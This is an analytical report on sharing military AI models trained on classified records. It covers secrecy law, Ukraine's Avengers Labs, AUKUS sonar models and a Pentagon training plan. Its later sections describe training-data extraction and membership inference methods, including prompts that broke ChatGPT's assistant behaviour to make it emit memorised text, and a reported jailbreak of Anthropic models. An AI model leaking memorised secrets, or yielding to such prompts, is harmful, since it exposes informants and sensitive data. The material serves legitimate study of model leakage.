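# Sharing AI models trained on secret data without revealing the data

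## Sharing a model instead of the data it was trained on

Armies, navies and intelligence agencies hold large stores of secret reports, satellite images and sensor recordings that can be used to train AI models. Their allies would often like to use such models. One proposal is for a country to train a model on its secret records and share the model but not the records. People in the defence business disagree about whether this would still reveal the records or something about them. The question involves both machine learning and secrecy law.

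GDIT, an American contractor that works on the networks US forces use to exchange information with partner countries, tells its customers that teams on those networks can share models at different classification levels "without revealing the data used to train them". *Securing Sensitive AI* (Amaya and McDonald, 2025), written for another American contractor, ECS, says that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification" because an attacker can extract secrets from them. It recommends that agencies restrict access to such a model by default and lower its classification only in rare cases, with technical evidence that it does not leak. Both companies have a commercial interest in their positions. GDIT would like looser policy so that its networks can carry more, and ECS sells the risk assessments that a cautious agency would need. GDIT offers no test to support its claim,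 and Amaya and McDonald list kinds of attack without reporting how often any of them succeeds.

### What training does

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very long list of numbers, its weights, together with a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the numbers. The developer runs some examples through the model, scores how far its outputs fall from the right answers (the score is the "loss"), and calculates for each weight which way, and how steeply, a change would alter the loss. Those slopes together form the gradient. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

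new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss on these examples

The developer repeats this thousands or millions of times. Someone who opens the finished file sees only numbers, not documents, which makes GDIT's claim plausible. ECS's claim is also plausible, because the final weights equal the starting weights plus the sum of all these small steps, and the developer computed each step from particular records.

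Few agencies would train a large language model from scratch. They are more likely to fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialized set of data. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights for everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas including a document in a query affects the answer to that query but leaves the weights unchanged. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had so far let models read classified data but not learn from it, and was discussing plans to let companies train models on such data.

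An owner can give an ally access to a model in two ways. With black-box access, the owner runs the model on its own computers, and the ally sends queries and receives answers. The owner can log the queries, refuse some of them, or end the arrangement. With white-box access, the ally holds the model's weights, so it can run the model without anyone watching, inspect the weights directly, and train the model further. If the owner fine-tuned a model that anyone can download, the ally can also subtract the public weights from the ones it received to find exactly how the secret data changed them.

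### What makes information secret

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the American rules for classifying information, and the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees them. An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, it falls into one of eight categories, and the official can identify or describe the damage that unauthorised disclosure would do to national security. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The categories include weapons, military plans, information from foreign governments, and intelligence sources and methods, meaning the people, devices and techniques used to gather intelligence.

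To read a classified document, a person must have both a clearance and a need to know, meaning that they need that particular information to do an official job. A submarine analyst with a Top Secret clearance, for example, is not entitled to read the file of an informant in an embassy. This rule is hard to apply to a model, because one set of weights may mix material from hundreds of separately restricted compartments. In Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, said that if the whole department uses the same model, the model may expose information to staff who should not have it.

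The order also requires people who reproduce, extract or summarise classified information to carry its markings forward to any new document. It was written in 2009 without model weights in mind, and it is unclear whether weights reproduce, extract or summarise the reports a model was trained on. Guidance from ISOO (2026) confirms that the order governs the use of classified information with AI and forbids staff to enter such information into systems without the proper accreditation. The guidance contains no rule for classifying a model that an agency has trained on classified data. The two contractors can therefore disagree without either contradicting a published instruction on the point.

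### Why allies want this

Allies want each other's models because one country's data is usually too limited. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) notes that militaries may not have datasets large enough for training. *Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019), which presents work sponsored by the US Army and the British Ministry of Defence, adds that each partner's data may be missing whole categories. A navy that patrols the North Atlantic may have hundreds of recordings of one class of submarine but none of a class that stays in the Pacific, and more Atlantic recordings will not teach its classifier to recognise the Pacific class.

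Verma and colleagues also estimated what a partner's data is worth. For a simplified learning problem, in which a model has to learn which output belongs to each of a fixed set of inputs, they approximated its precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct) as

p = 1 − C₀ · e^(−2Q(1−ν))

Here Q is the amount of training data, ν the share of it that is noise, and C₀ a constant that depends on the task. The amount of clean data, Q(1−ν), is what matters. A partner's records help if they add to it, which copies of data a country already has do not. The formula assumes little noise and is not a forecast for a real sonar system, but it explains why the most attractive partner is one whose sensors are in other places.

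The direct remedy is to pool the records, and governments sometimes do. Ukraine agreed in August 2026 to open its store of battlefield images to British companies and researchers, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. But raw records may expose details of the equipment that collected them, which Verma and colleagues gave as a reason for partners to exchange models and keep their training data. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (2019) adds that a shared image can reveal the camera's location. The sharpness of a satellite photograph, even one of an ordinary car park, also shows how fine a detail the satellite can resolve.

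### Two models that country A would like to give away

Suppose country A has two models it wants to share with an ally, B. A made one of them by fine-tuning a language model that anyone can download on 100,000 intelligence reports, so that it answers questions and drafts assessments much as A's own analysts would. Some of the reports name informants, others are based on intercepted messages, and a few thousand draw on material from another government, C.

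The other model is a sonar classifier. It takes a stretch of underwater sound and returns a probability for each class of submarine. A trained it on recordings that its ships and seabed microphones made of foreign submarines over many years. The navy that owns those submarines knows what they sound like, but it doesn't know that A has the recordings, where A's microphones are, how faint a sound they pick up, or how close A's own boats came to the submarines.

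The two models could reveal their training data in different ways. The language model produces text, which is also what A trained it on, so it could in principle reproduce one of the reports. The classifier produces only a few probabilities and will never play back a recording in ordinary use. The models also differ in how much of their training data they could store. At 1,000 words each, the reports amount to roughly 600 megabytes of text, while a language model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 gigabytes, over two hundred times as much. A classifier with 5 million four-byte weights takes up 20 megabytes, while a thousand hours of sound, at 10,000 two-byte samples a second, takes up 72 gigabytes. So the language model has room for every report, and the classifier has room for only a tiny fraction of the recordings. These sizes limit what the models could contain but are not evidence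 of what they do contain, and even a tiny fraction might include the recording that A most wants to protect.

### The case for sharing

The argument that A can safely hand over either model rests on five premises.

1. B receives only the weights, and none of the records.
2. B cannot recover the records from the weights.
3. B cannot infer other secrets from the weights.
4. Premises 2 and 3 stay true for later holders of the weights and against better attacks.
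5. Those who supplied the data allow the release.

GDIT's sentence covers the first two and perhaps the third. Amaya and McDonald reject the second and third by default but would let an agency make an exception when it can define exactly what is sensitive, prove that the model does not reveal it, test that proof with simulated attacks, and keep monitoring afterwards.

Premise 1 mostly requires A to be careful about what it sends with the model. A has to leave out the training set, the test examples, the training logs and any sample recordings that would help B check its installation. This makes it harder for B to learn what the model can and cannot do, which B needs to know before relying on it. For this reason, Stanley-Lockman recommends that allies document where data and models come from, but a good account of where the sonar recordings came from would itself be secret.

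Premise 2 is that B cannot recover the records themselves from the model. Researchers call a model's retention of particular examples memorisation, and the retrieval of those examples training-data extraction. To claim that B cannot extract records, A first has to define what counts as extraction. If the language model writes a plausible report about a famous missile factory, B may have gained nothing that it could not have read in a newspaper, so the test has to compare what B can learn with the model and without it. A also has to assume some level of effort, since an officer typing questions is a much weaker opponent than a signals intelligence agency that has the weights on its own machines and a year to work on them. Finally, A has to decide how many failures it can accept. One recovered report in 100,000 is a rate of only 0.001 per cent, but even that may be too many if the report names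 an informant.

The danger with premise 3 is that B learns a secret without seeing any record. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. If B already holds an intercepted message and can tell that A trained on it, B learns that A intercepted it too. Model inversion (reconstructing a likely input or a hidden attribute of one) and property inference (learning facts about the training set as a whole) pose the same danger. Even without an attack, B can sometimes infer from the classifier's list of possible answers which submarines A has probably recorded. American law already recognises this sort of harm by letting officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal something that no single item does. For the premise to hold, A would need evidence on every fact about its collection that matters, which requires a complete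 list of those facts because A cannot test for a secret that it forgot to list.

Under premise 4, the same demands must hold over time. Weights are stored in a file that can be copied. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, observed that developers who openly publish a model's weights cannot rescind access once others hold them. A confidential transfer to one ally is far narrower than publication, but A is no better able to recall the model if B's copy reaches a contractor, a thief or a later and less friendly government. Under the executive order, officials normally set classification to end within 10 years and may extend it to 25, with exceptions for such things as the identity of a confidential human source. If A hands over a model in 2026, the model may have to withstand attacks in 2051, and a report that names an informant may need protection for even longer.

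Premise 5 is about permission, which good test results cannot replace. The suppliers include A's own agencies, some of which may have reserved the right to approve any onward release, and government C, which gave its material to A but not to B. Companies may also have a say, because most American defence contracts leave the rights in the data with the contractor, as Stanley-Lockman pointed out. If C refuses, A cannot simply remove C's reports from the trained model, because their effect is spread through the weights. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without them.

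### A different question: whether a model is too capable to share

A government may also hold back a model because of what people could do with it, whatever its training data. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The order of 12 June covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched the models off for all customers to comply. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details, but that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that keep people from using Fable 5 for tasks such as hacking. Anthropic considered the method narrow and the order unjustified. The department lifted the controls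 on 30 June, according to Xinhua.

European governments had been asking for access to Mythos, which finds and exploits software flaws better than most human specialists. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* described their frustration as Washington first cut them off and then let them back in. The dispute was about misuse, not the secrecy of training records.

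Country A could face either problem without the other. Its sonar classifier is a poor weapon but may still reveal the position of a microphone. A language model trained only on public text has no state secrets to leak, but it may still be too good at breaking into computers. The two problems therefore need different remedies. A filter that stops a model from writing attack code doesn't protect the informant in the secret reports, and deleting those reports from the training data doesn't make a model any worse at hacking.

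## What allies already exchange: Ukraine's training platform, AUKUS sonar models and the Pentagon's plan

Several governments have, or are planning, arrangements similar to what country A has in mind. Ukraine lets foreign companies train models on images from its war with Russia. Australia, Britain and the United States share models that analyse underwater sound. The Pentagon wants AI companies to train models on classified records in secure data centres. None of the public announcements about these arrangements mentions a test of how much the trained models reveal about their training data.

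### Ukraine: foreign companies train on the owner's platform

Ukraine runs two platforms on which companies can train models with combat data. One, the Brave1 Dataroom, opened in January 2026. It holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia uses against Ukraine, and companies use it to build interceptors that can find targets on their own. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence limited access to Ukrainian developers who pass a security check, according to its *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, supplied the software. More than 100 companies had access by June, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

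The other platform, Avengers Labs, is open to foreigners. The team behind DELTA, the system Ukraine's forces use to track the fighting, built it on 5 million battlefield frames in which tanks, artillery, infantry and drones are labelled. Most of the frames come straight from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding new ones. The ministry has trained its own target detector on them. It reported in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. Nobody outside the system has audited these numbers, as DroneXL (2026) pointed out, and the ministry gave no false-alarm rate.

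Resolution No. 310, which the Ukrainian Cabinet adopted in March 2026, allows foreign access to the platform. The prime minister called the scheme an "experimental project", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Cabinet launches project providing access to battlefield data* (2026). A company is barred if its owners or managers have ties to Russia, or if it owns a business there, is under Ukrainian or international sanctions, or operates in occupied territory. Eligible companies sign a licensing agreement with the ministry. These conditions limit who can train a model on the platform, but not what the model contains afterwards.

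Germany reached a data agreement with Ukraine in April, built on DELTA, according to DroneXL. In August, Britain became the first foreign country with access to Avengers Labs. Its defence ministry is choosing up to 12 companies by competition, and the winners can start once Ukraine has finished its export-control procedures (YAC News, *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs*, 2026). *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Denmark signed a letter of intent on AI and data in November. *Danish Military Joins Ukraine's AI Lab* (Teige, 2026) reports that the Danish military's new AI centre also signed an access agreement, so the platform now admits a foreign military body as well as companies.

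#### What the partners see

Published accounts differ on what partners get. The ministry promised "secure training of models without direct access to sensitive databases" in its announcement of the resolution, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*. But Ritters (2026) wrote in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that an online portal gives allied governments and companies "direct access" to more than two million hours of combat drone footage.

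The accounts conflict partly because they refer to different data. Military Times reported that partners have no direct access to *other* sensitive databases linked to DELTA, which does not rule out access to the training images. The ministry says the platform offers work with large volumes of annotated photos and video. Ritters's figure of two million hours cannot refer to the labelled set, because 5 million frames would make about 56 hours of continuous video at 25 frames a second. It probably describes Ukraine's whole archive.

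CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that each company receives controlled access to data chosen for its needs, while the full database stays under Ukrainian control. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian volunteer group that works on drones, told CEPA that a company building a Shahed interceptor, for example, needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles but no pictures of trenches. The British companies will work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset, according to the Ukrainian ministry (cited in Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*).

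Most likely, partners can work with a labelled selection of data on Ukraine's platform but cannot take copies away. This restriction is weaker than premise 1, under which B never receives a record, because an engineer who can look at an image can remember it or photograph the screen. Ukraine accepts that risk because developers need to look at their data to find out why a model fails. For example, Russian crews fit their tanks with cages and improvised armour, and a developer who never sees the pictures may not work out why the model has stopped recognising the tanks.

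#### What leaves the platform

The companies use Avengers Labs to train models that they will run elsewhere. Three AI products from the platform are already in use at the front, according to the ministry's figures in YAC News. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that Britain is considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". The images stay on the platform, but companies take away the weights they computed from them. Whoever holds those weights is in B's position, and Ukraine depends on premise 2 just as A would.

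The safeguards that Ukraine has announced apply before and during training. Yuriy Myronenko, a deputy defence minister, told Military Times that the platform's security follows standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and that one of the Big Four consulting firms audits it every year. Such an audit can show that outsiders can't break in and that users can't copy files, but it doesn't measure how much a model has memorised. The ministry's announcements mention no inspection of trained weights before a company takes them out, and a company that supplies its own training code could deliberately hide images in the weights. In the UK government's *Joint declaration of intent*, Britain and Ukraine list "joint assurance" as an aim of their cooperation. That could come to include leakage tests, but the phrase doesn't commit either side to them.

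Ukraine may not need such tests as badly as country A does. The ministry anonymises the data and releases it after a delay, and much of it shows Russian equipment, which Russia can already recognise. If an old frame leaked without its time and place, Russia would mainly learn how good Ukrainian cameras are. The protection depends on details that the ministry has not given in its announcements, such as the length of the delay. It also depends on whether the anonymisation hides identifiable backgrounds, since a ruined church or a bend in a river can reveal a location without coordinates.

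One of the main uses the ministry describes for models trained on its data is steering a drone through its final approach without an operator. Such a model has to run on the drone, and drones crash on the Russian side of the front. Unless the maker has protected the chip, Russian engineers can recover the weights from a wreck and study them for as long as they like. For this kind of weapon, a leak to Russia is a more immediate worry than a leak to Britain or Denmark, so the training data has to be safe to lose before any ally is involved, which Country A's intelligence reports and submarine recordings are not.

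### AUKUS: models that listen for submarines

The closest real counterpart to country A's sonar classifier comes from AUKUS, the security partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed in 2021. Its first part is a plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and its second, Pillar II, covers joint work on other technologies, including AI. In the first AUKUS AI trial, at Upavon in England in April 2023, the three countries ran jointly developed AI on one another's autonomous vehicles in a surveillance exercise, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023).

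The submarine work centres on the P-8, a Boeing patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. Its crew drop sonobuoys, floating devices that listen underwater and radio the sound to the aircraft. Software helps the crew decide whether a noise comes from a submarine and, if so, which kind.

In December 2023 Dstl (2023), the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced that British algorithms had processed data aboard US maritime patrol aircraft for the first time. In this case an ally's model did go to another country's data. Michael Horowitz, who then ran AUKUS matters day to day at the Pentagon, described the next step to Breaking Defense in May 2024 (*P-8 'trilateral algorithm' to hit field this year*). He said the three countries had worked together on an algorithm for the P-8 with which "we can access and process sonobuoy data from each other's sonobuoys". Breaking Defense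 expected it to be in service by the end of that year.

The partners tested new versions of their models against each other in March 2025 during Black Widow, a US Navy exercise. A few months later, during the exercise Talisman Sabre, AI flew on an Australian P-8A for the first time, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025). It ran live within the aircraft's systems and analysed data for the crew, who kept control of decisions.

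Britain is further behind. In June 2026 it was still waiting to fly the shared AUKUS algorithms on its own aircraft, two and a half years after British algorithms first ran on American ones. The defence ministry told Parliament on 2 June that the partners had developed algorithms for AUKUS nations' P-8s, according to the UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026). When an MP then asked whether AI had yet been deployed on the Royal Air Force's own aircraft, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, answered on 10 June that the algorithms were "planned to be flown on our P8 aircraft in the future", as Parallel Parliament's *Boeing P-8* (2026) records. He added that Britain was, for now, benefiting from data and lessons that its partners gained by using them.

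#### Whose recordings trained the models

The three governments have not said whose recordings they used. Captain Adam Allica, who leads the Australian side of the project, said the forces had "pooled resources" to develop the models. Michael Moore, its country project lead, credited "the best data and expertise from across the AUKUS partnership". Moore's remark suggests that more than one country contributed recordings, but he didn't say whether those recordings crossed a border.

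The difference matters to the case for sharing. If the three navies pooled their recordings and trained on them, each already had access to all the data, and the finished model could reveal little to any of them. If each navy trained a model on its own recordings and shared only the model, AUKUS has done what country A proposes, and either trusts premises 2 and 3 or accepts the risk that they are false. The tests of models "against each other" are consistent with either possibility.

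Horowitz's description also shows that AUKUS shares data as well as models, since the trilateral algorithm is meant to let one country's aircraft use data from another country's sonobuoys. Breaking Defense explained why this is a large concession even within the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Like country A's recordings, sonobuoy data reveals the reach and position of the sensors and which submarines a country is following, and a model trained on it may do the same. Allies willing to exchange the recordings have less to fear from sharing the model, so the AUKUS flights are weak evidence that a country could safely share such a model with an ally it would not trust with the recordings.

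The partners probably have more than black-box access to each other's models. A model that runs on an aircraft's own systems must have its weights on board, although the owner could encrypt the file or forbid the host to open it. The British ministry also told Parliament about an AUKUS AI Toolbox, which will let partners "rapidly train, re-train and share AI models". A partner that retrains a model on its own machines needs the model's weights. Early versions of the toolbox have been tested at a British Army experiment.

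The partners' rights to use those weights are less clear. In May 2024 Horowitz acknowledged that the partners were still working out who would own the data and the development rights in joint technology. They signed a project arrangement on AI and autonomy the same year. When an MP asked for its full scope, Pollard said in general terms that it aimed to speed up joint work on autonomous and AI systems and make them more trustworthy and resilient, according to Parallel Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026). The tests that the governments have announced check whether the models work. The governments have published no results on whether a partner could learn anything about the recordings from the models.

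### The Pentagon: training on classified records

The Pentagon's plan doesn't involve allies yet, but it would produce the first American language models of the kind country A wants to share. MIT Technology Review first reported the plan in March 2026, citing a US defence official, and The Decoder summarised it. The department would place a copy of a company's model in an accredited data centre and train it there on classified material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that might take part. Earlier contracts had only let companies train older image-recognition models or use data that anyone can buy.

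As in Ukraine, the model is brought to the data. The department would keep ownership of the records, and company employees would see them only in rare cases and with a security clearance. That is stricter than Avengers Labs, where working with the images is part of the service. The Decoder does not say who would own the trained weights. If the company could take them back to improve its commercial products, it would also take what the model had learned from the secret reports, and guarding the data centre would protect only the original files.

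Aalok Mehta warned that staff with different clearances would use the same model, which may be a harder problem than keeping the records away from the company. An ordinary search system can handle this by checking each document against the user's permissions before showing it, so a logistics officer and an informant's case officer can type the same question and get different results. That check doesn't work once the department has trained a model on the informant's file, because the model can answer from what it learned without retrieving a document that the system could withhold.

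The department could train a separate model for each set of permissions. But if the records fall into n restricted compartments and a user may have access to any combination of them, it would need up to 2ⁿ models, or 1,024 for ten compartments. It could instead train a single model and limit it to people with access to all ten, but that would exclude most of the staff the model is meant to help. A third option is to train only on material that every intended user may read and supply the rest as documents in the query, where the system can still check permissions. This would lose some of the plan's intended benefit, because a model trained on thousands of assessments may learn patterns that a few documents in a query would not reveal.

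Allies are also users with different clearances, usually much lower ones. A model the Pentagon trained for everyone at headquarters would therefore be one of the hardest to share with Britain or Japan, because data from a single compartment closed to foreigners could be enough to block it. An agency that expects to share a model has to decide to do so before training and choose the records accordingly. Under American law, it may also need to settle who can pass on the weights, even within its own government.

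The official said the department would begin with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models perform. The Decoder mentions only performance as the aim, but such a trial would also be a good way to measure leakage. Researchers could attack the model freely, compare the results with the real training images and publish everything, because none of it would be secret. The June memorandum, NSPM-11, has since made training of this kind more likely.

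### The arrangements side by side

| | Ukraine's Avengers Labs | AUKUS P-8 models | Pentagon plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | Companies' models go in, and trained models come out | Models, and some live sonobuoy data | Companies' models go into government data centres |
| What stays | The images, which partners can work with but not download | Not public: the recordings may or may not have crossed borders | The classified records |
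| Who holds the trained weights | Apparently the companies, and any drone that carries the model | Partner aircraft that run the models, perhaps in encrypted form | Not stated |
| Published leakage tests | None; the yearly audit covers the platform's security | None; the announced tests concern performance | None; the first trial is to measure performance on unclassified data |

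## Memorisation and training-data extraction

Researchers have recovered training text from many language models, sometimes hundreds of consecutive words. The second premise in the case for sharing, that B cannot recover the records from the weights, is therefore false as a general claim about language models. Country A needs to know how often a report that occurs only once in the training data can be recovered, and whether it can predict which reports those would be. Nearly all the experiments use text, so they are much less relevant to A's sonar classifier than to its language model.

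### What counts as memorised

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce text, the software picks a token, adds it to the prompt and repeats. The probability of getting a particular passage y after a prompt p is therefore a product:

q(y | p) = q(y₁ | p) × q(y₂ | p, y₁) × q(y₃ | p, y₁, y₂) × …

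Even if each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90 per cent, the model will reproduce the whole passage only about once in 200 attempts.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which concerns a model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its output, so a model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

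The simplest measure is verbatim completion. The tester gives the model the opening (the prefix) of a training document, has it generate the most probable next token at each step, and checks whether the output matches the original. By convention, a match counts only if it is at least 50 tokens long, about 37 words, because shorter matches can be coincidences.

Extraction probability accounts for repeated attempts. If the model produces a passage with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Suppose that after a certain sentence, the model gives an informant's name with a probability of 1 per cent and a more common name with a probability of 5 per cent. A verbatim completion test would miss this leak, but someone who samples 300 answers has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the informant's name at least once.

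Counterfactual memorisation is the difference that one example made to the model. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis on fine-tuned medical models, gives a formula that amounts to

mem(x) = E[M(T(S), x)] − E[M(T(S′), x)]

Here x is the example, T is the training procedure, S is a random training set that includes x, S′ is one that leaves it out, M is the trained model's performance on x, and E is the average over many training runs. A stock phrase scores near zero because models predict it well with or without x in the training set. An informant's name scores high if only models trained on the report containing it can supply it. Of the three measures, this one is closest to what A needs to know, but it requires many training runs, so most studies test completions instead.

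### Why a good model still stores rare examples

A model can memorise secrets even if it handles new text about as well as its training text. Researchers once assumed that such a model had learned general patterns and had little to leak, but that reasoning relies on average performance. Suppose one of 100,000 training reports contains the words "our contact at the plant is", followed by a name. The model can use general patterns to predict that a name comes next, and perhaps from which country, but nothing in the other reports predicts which name. A training step can reduce the loss on that token only by making that name more probable after those words. Memorising the name barely changes the average loss over millions of tokens, so the model still looks as if it has learned only general patterns.

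Storing rare examples can also make a model better. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) write in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, citing a 2020 paper by Feldman and Zhang, that some memorisation helps when many kinds of case appear only once or twice in the training data. If one report describes an unusual missile, a model that stores the details will do better on the next report about it. In the same training step, the model may also store the name of the engineer who supplied those details.

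### How an extraction study works

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues first extracted training text from a large language model in 2021, using OpenAI's GPT-2. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes the method. Carlini's team generated a large volume of text by prompting the model with snippets of internet text, then ranked the output by how likely it was to come from the training data, which amounts to a membership test on each passage. One useful sign is that the model gives a passage a much higher probability than a smaller model does. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues scaled the approach up and recovered gigabytes of training data from various models. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave as an assistant, which hid much of what it had memorised, but Nasr's team found prompts that broke this behaviour and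 made it output training text.

The last step is to check the candidates against the training data. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) did this with a search engine for public training corpora. They required a match of 50 consecutive tokens, kept a separate count that allowed a few mismatches, and threw out matches that only repeated a few words.

A match doesn't always show memorisation, because a good model can complete a predictable sentence that it never trained on. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training ended and 5,000 from afterwards. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54 per cent of the older passages. From the newer passages, they calculated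 a false-positive rate of 1.84 per cent, so about a quarter of the older matches could be due to predictability. With 50 tokens, the rate for the older passages fell to 0.74 per cent, and the only match among the newer ones was text that had probably been in the training data.

They turned this comparison into a test. Score a suspect passage by its probability, do the same for N similar passages that the model never trained on, and calculate

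p = (1 + number of those passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small p means that predictability is a poor explanation for the suspect's score. By this standard, a model can have memorised far more than anyone could sample from it. The team compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B gave to Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gave to a later book by Brown. The model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the older novel, but only 12.3 per cent would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorised passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second.

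### What raises the rate

Larger models reproduce more of their training data. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of 1,000 passages that each occur once in the Pile, a public training set. They gave each model 50 tokens from a passage, generated 20 possible continuations and checked whether the top-ranked one matched the next 50 tokens exactly. It matched for 19.8 per cent of passages with a model of 125 million weights and 70.6 per cent with one of 6 billion. The benchmark's designers chose passages that are fairly easy to extract, so the figures show the effect of size but are far too high for an average document.

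Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, found the same trend with real personal details. He took 500 documents from the Pile that contain an email address or phone number, gave each model the text just before that detail, and sampled 32 continuations. He counted a leak if the model produced the address or number, unless it also did so after an unrelated prefix. The leak rate rose from 5.6 per cent for a model with 410 million weights to 16.6 per cent for one with 6.9 billion. Country A's model has 70 billion weights, about ten times as many as the larger of these.

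Longer prompts help the attacker up to a point. Szep and colleagues found that success rose sharply as the prefix grew from 25 to 50 tokens and only slightly beyond that, while Maricato found that 16 tokens were enough.

Repetition has the largest effect on memorisation in most controlled experiments. Famous books are therefore a poor guide to how much a model will memorise of a secret report, since copies and quotations of *The Da Vinci Code* are all over the internet. Extra passes over the training data have a similar effect, because three passes over a document that occurs once produce three training steps from it. According to *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, models tend to lose examples from early in training unless the developer trains on them again. This does little to protect A's reports, because they come last, during fine-tuning.

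A cannot easily use a trial run to predict what its model will memorise. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found it hard to forecast what a large model will memorise from smaller models or from earlier stages of its training.

### Fine-tuning on sensitive records

Experiments on fine-tuned models come closest to A's case, but their results differ greatly. Most use LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers that is added to them.

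Al Sahili and colleagues report the highest extraction rates for secrets that occur once. They fine-tuned two small models, of 1 and 1.5 billion weights, on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They mixed 2,000 emails that contained a phone number with 14,500 ordinary ones, and repeated some of the 2,000 up to five times. They then gave each model the text before the phone number and took the single most probable continuation. For emails that occurred once, this recovered 33.5 per cent of the numbers from one model and 44.8 per cent from the other. For emails that occurred five times, the rates were 73.6 and 94.4 per cent. The effect of fine-tuning may be smaller than these rates suggest, because the Enron emails have been public for two decades and the original models may already have been trained on them.

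Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, got far lower rates for secrets that occurred once. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 training examples, repeating each between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion weights. When every model had the same learning rate and three passes over the data, they recovered 0.8 per cent of the secrets that occurred once from one model and none from the other three. Across the four models, recovery ranged from 0 to 88.1 per cent for secrets that occurred 10 times and from 45.8 to 100 per cent for those that occurred 50 times. They also trained one model repeatedly on the same 50 secrets, changing only how often the secrets occurred, and recovery went from 0 to 98 per cent.

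They then gave each model the settings that made it most useful, as a real developer would. The rate for secrets that occurred once ranged from 0.3 to 29.8 per cent. The highest rate came from Gemma-3-1B, which had leaked none of these secrets under the common settings and whose results varied widely between training runs. A low rate under one training recipe is therefore weak evidence of a low rate under another, even for the same model and the same kind of secret.

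Szep and colleagues worked with 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital, which resemble intelligence reports in that the names are incidental to the substance. The models learned to write a follow-up plan from the rest of the summary, so names appeared in their inputs but not in the text they were trained to produce. An attacker who took the most probable continuation recovered between 1 and 40 names from each of seven fine-tuned models. The same attack recovered between 1 and 51 names from each model before it was trained on the hospital's records, presumably because the models produced common names. When the attacker also knew the first letter of the name, the count for the smallest Llama model rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but for larger models it often fell. How often a name occurred in the data explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the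 models produced it.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) also favours A, reporting that LoRA fine-tuning is highly resistant to extraction even under loose definitions of memorisation. Its set-up resembles Carlini's, in which the attacker starts from an almost empty prompt, whereas Al Sahili's and Noor's attackers have the text just before the secret.

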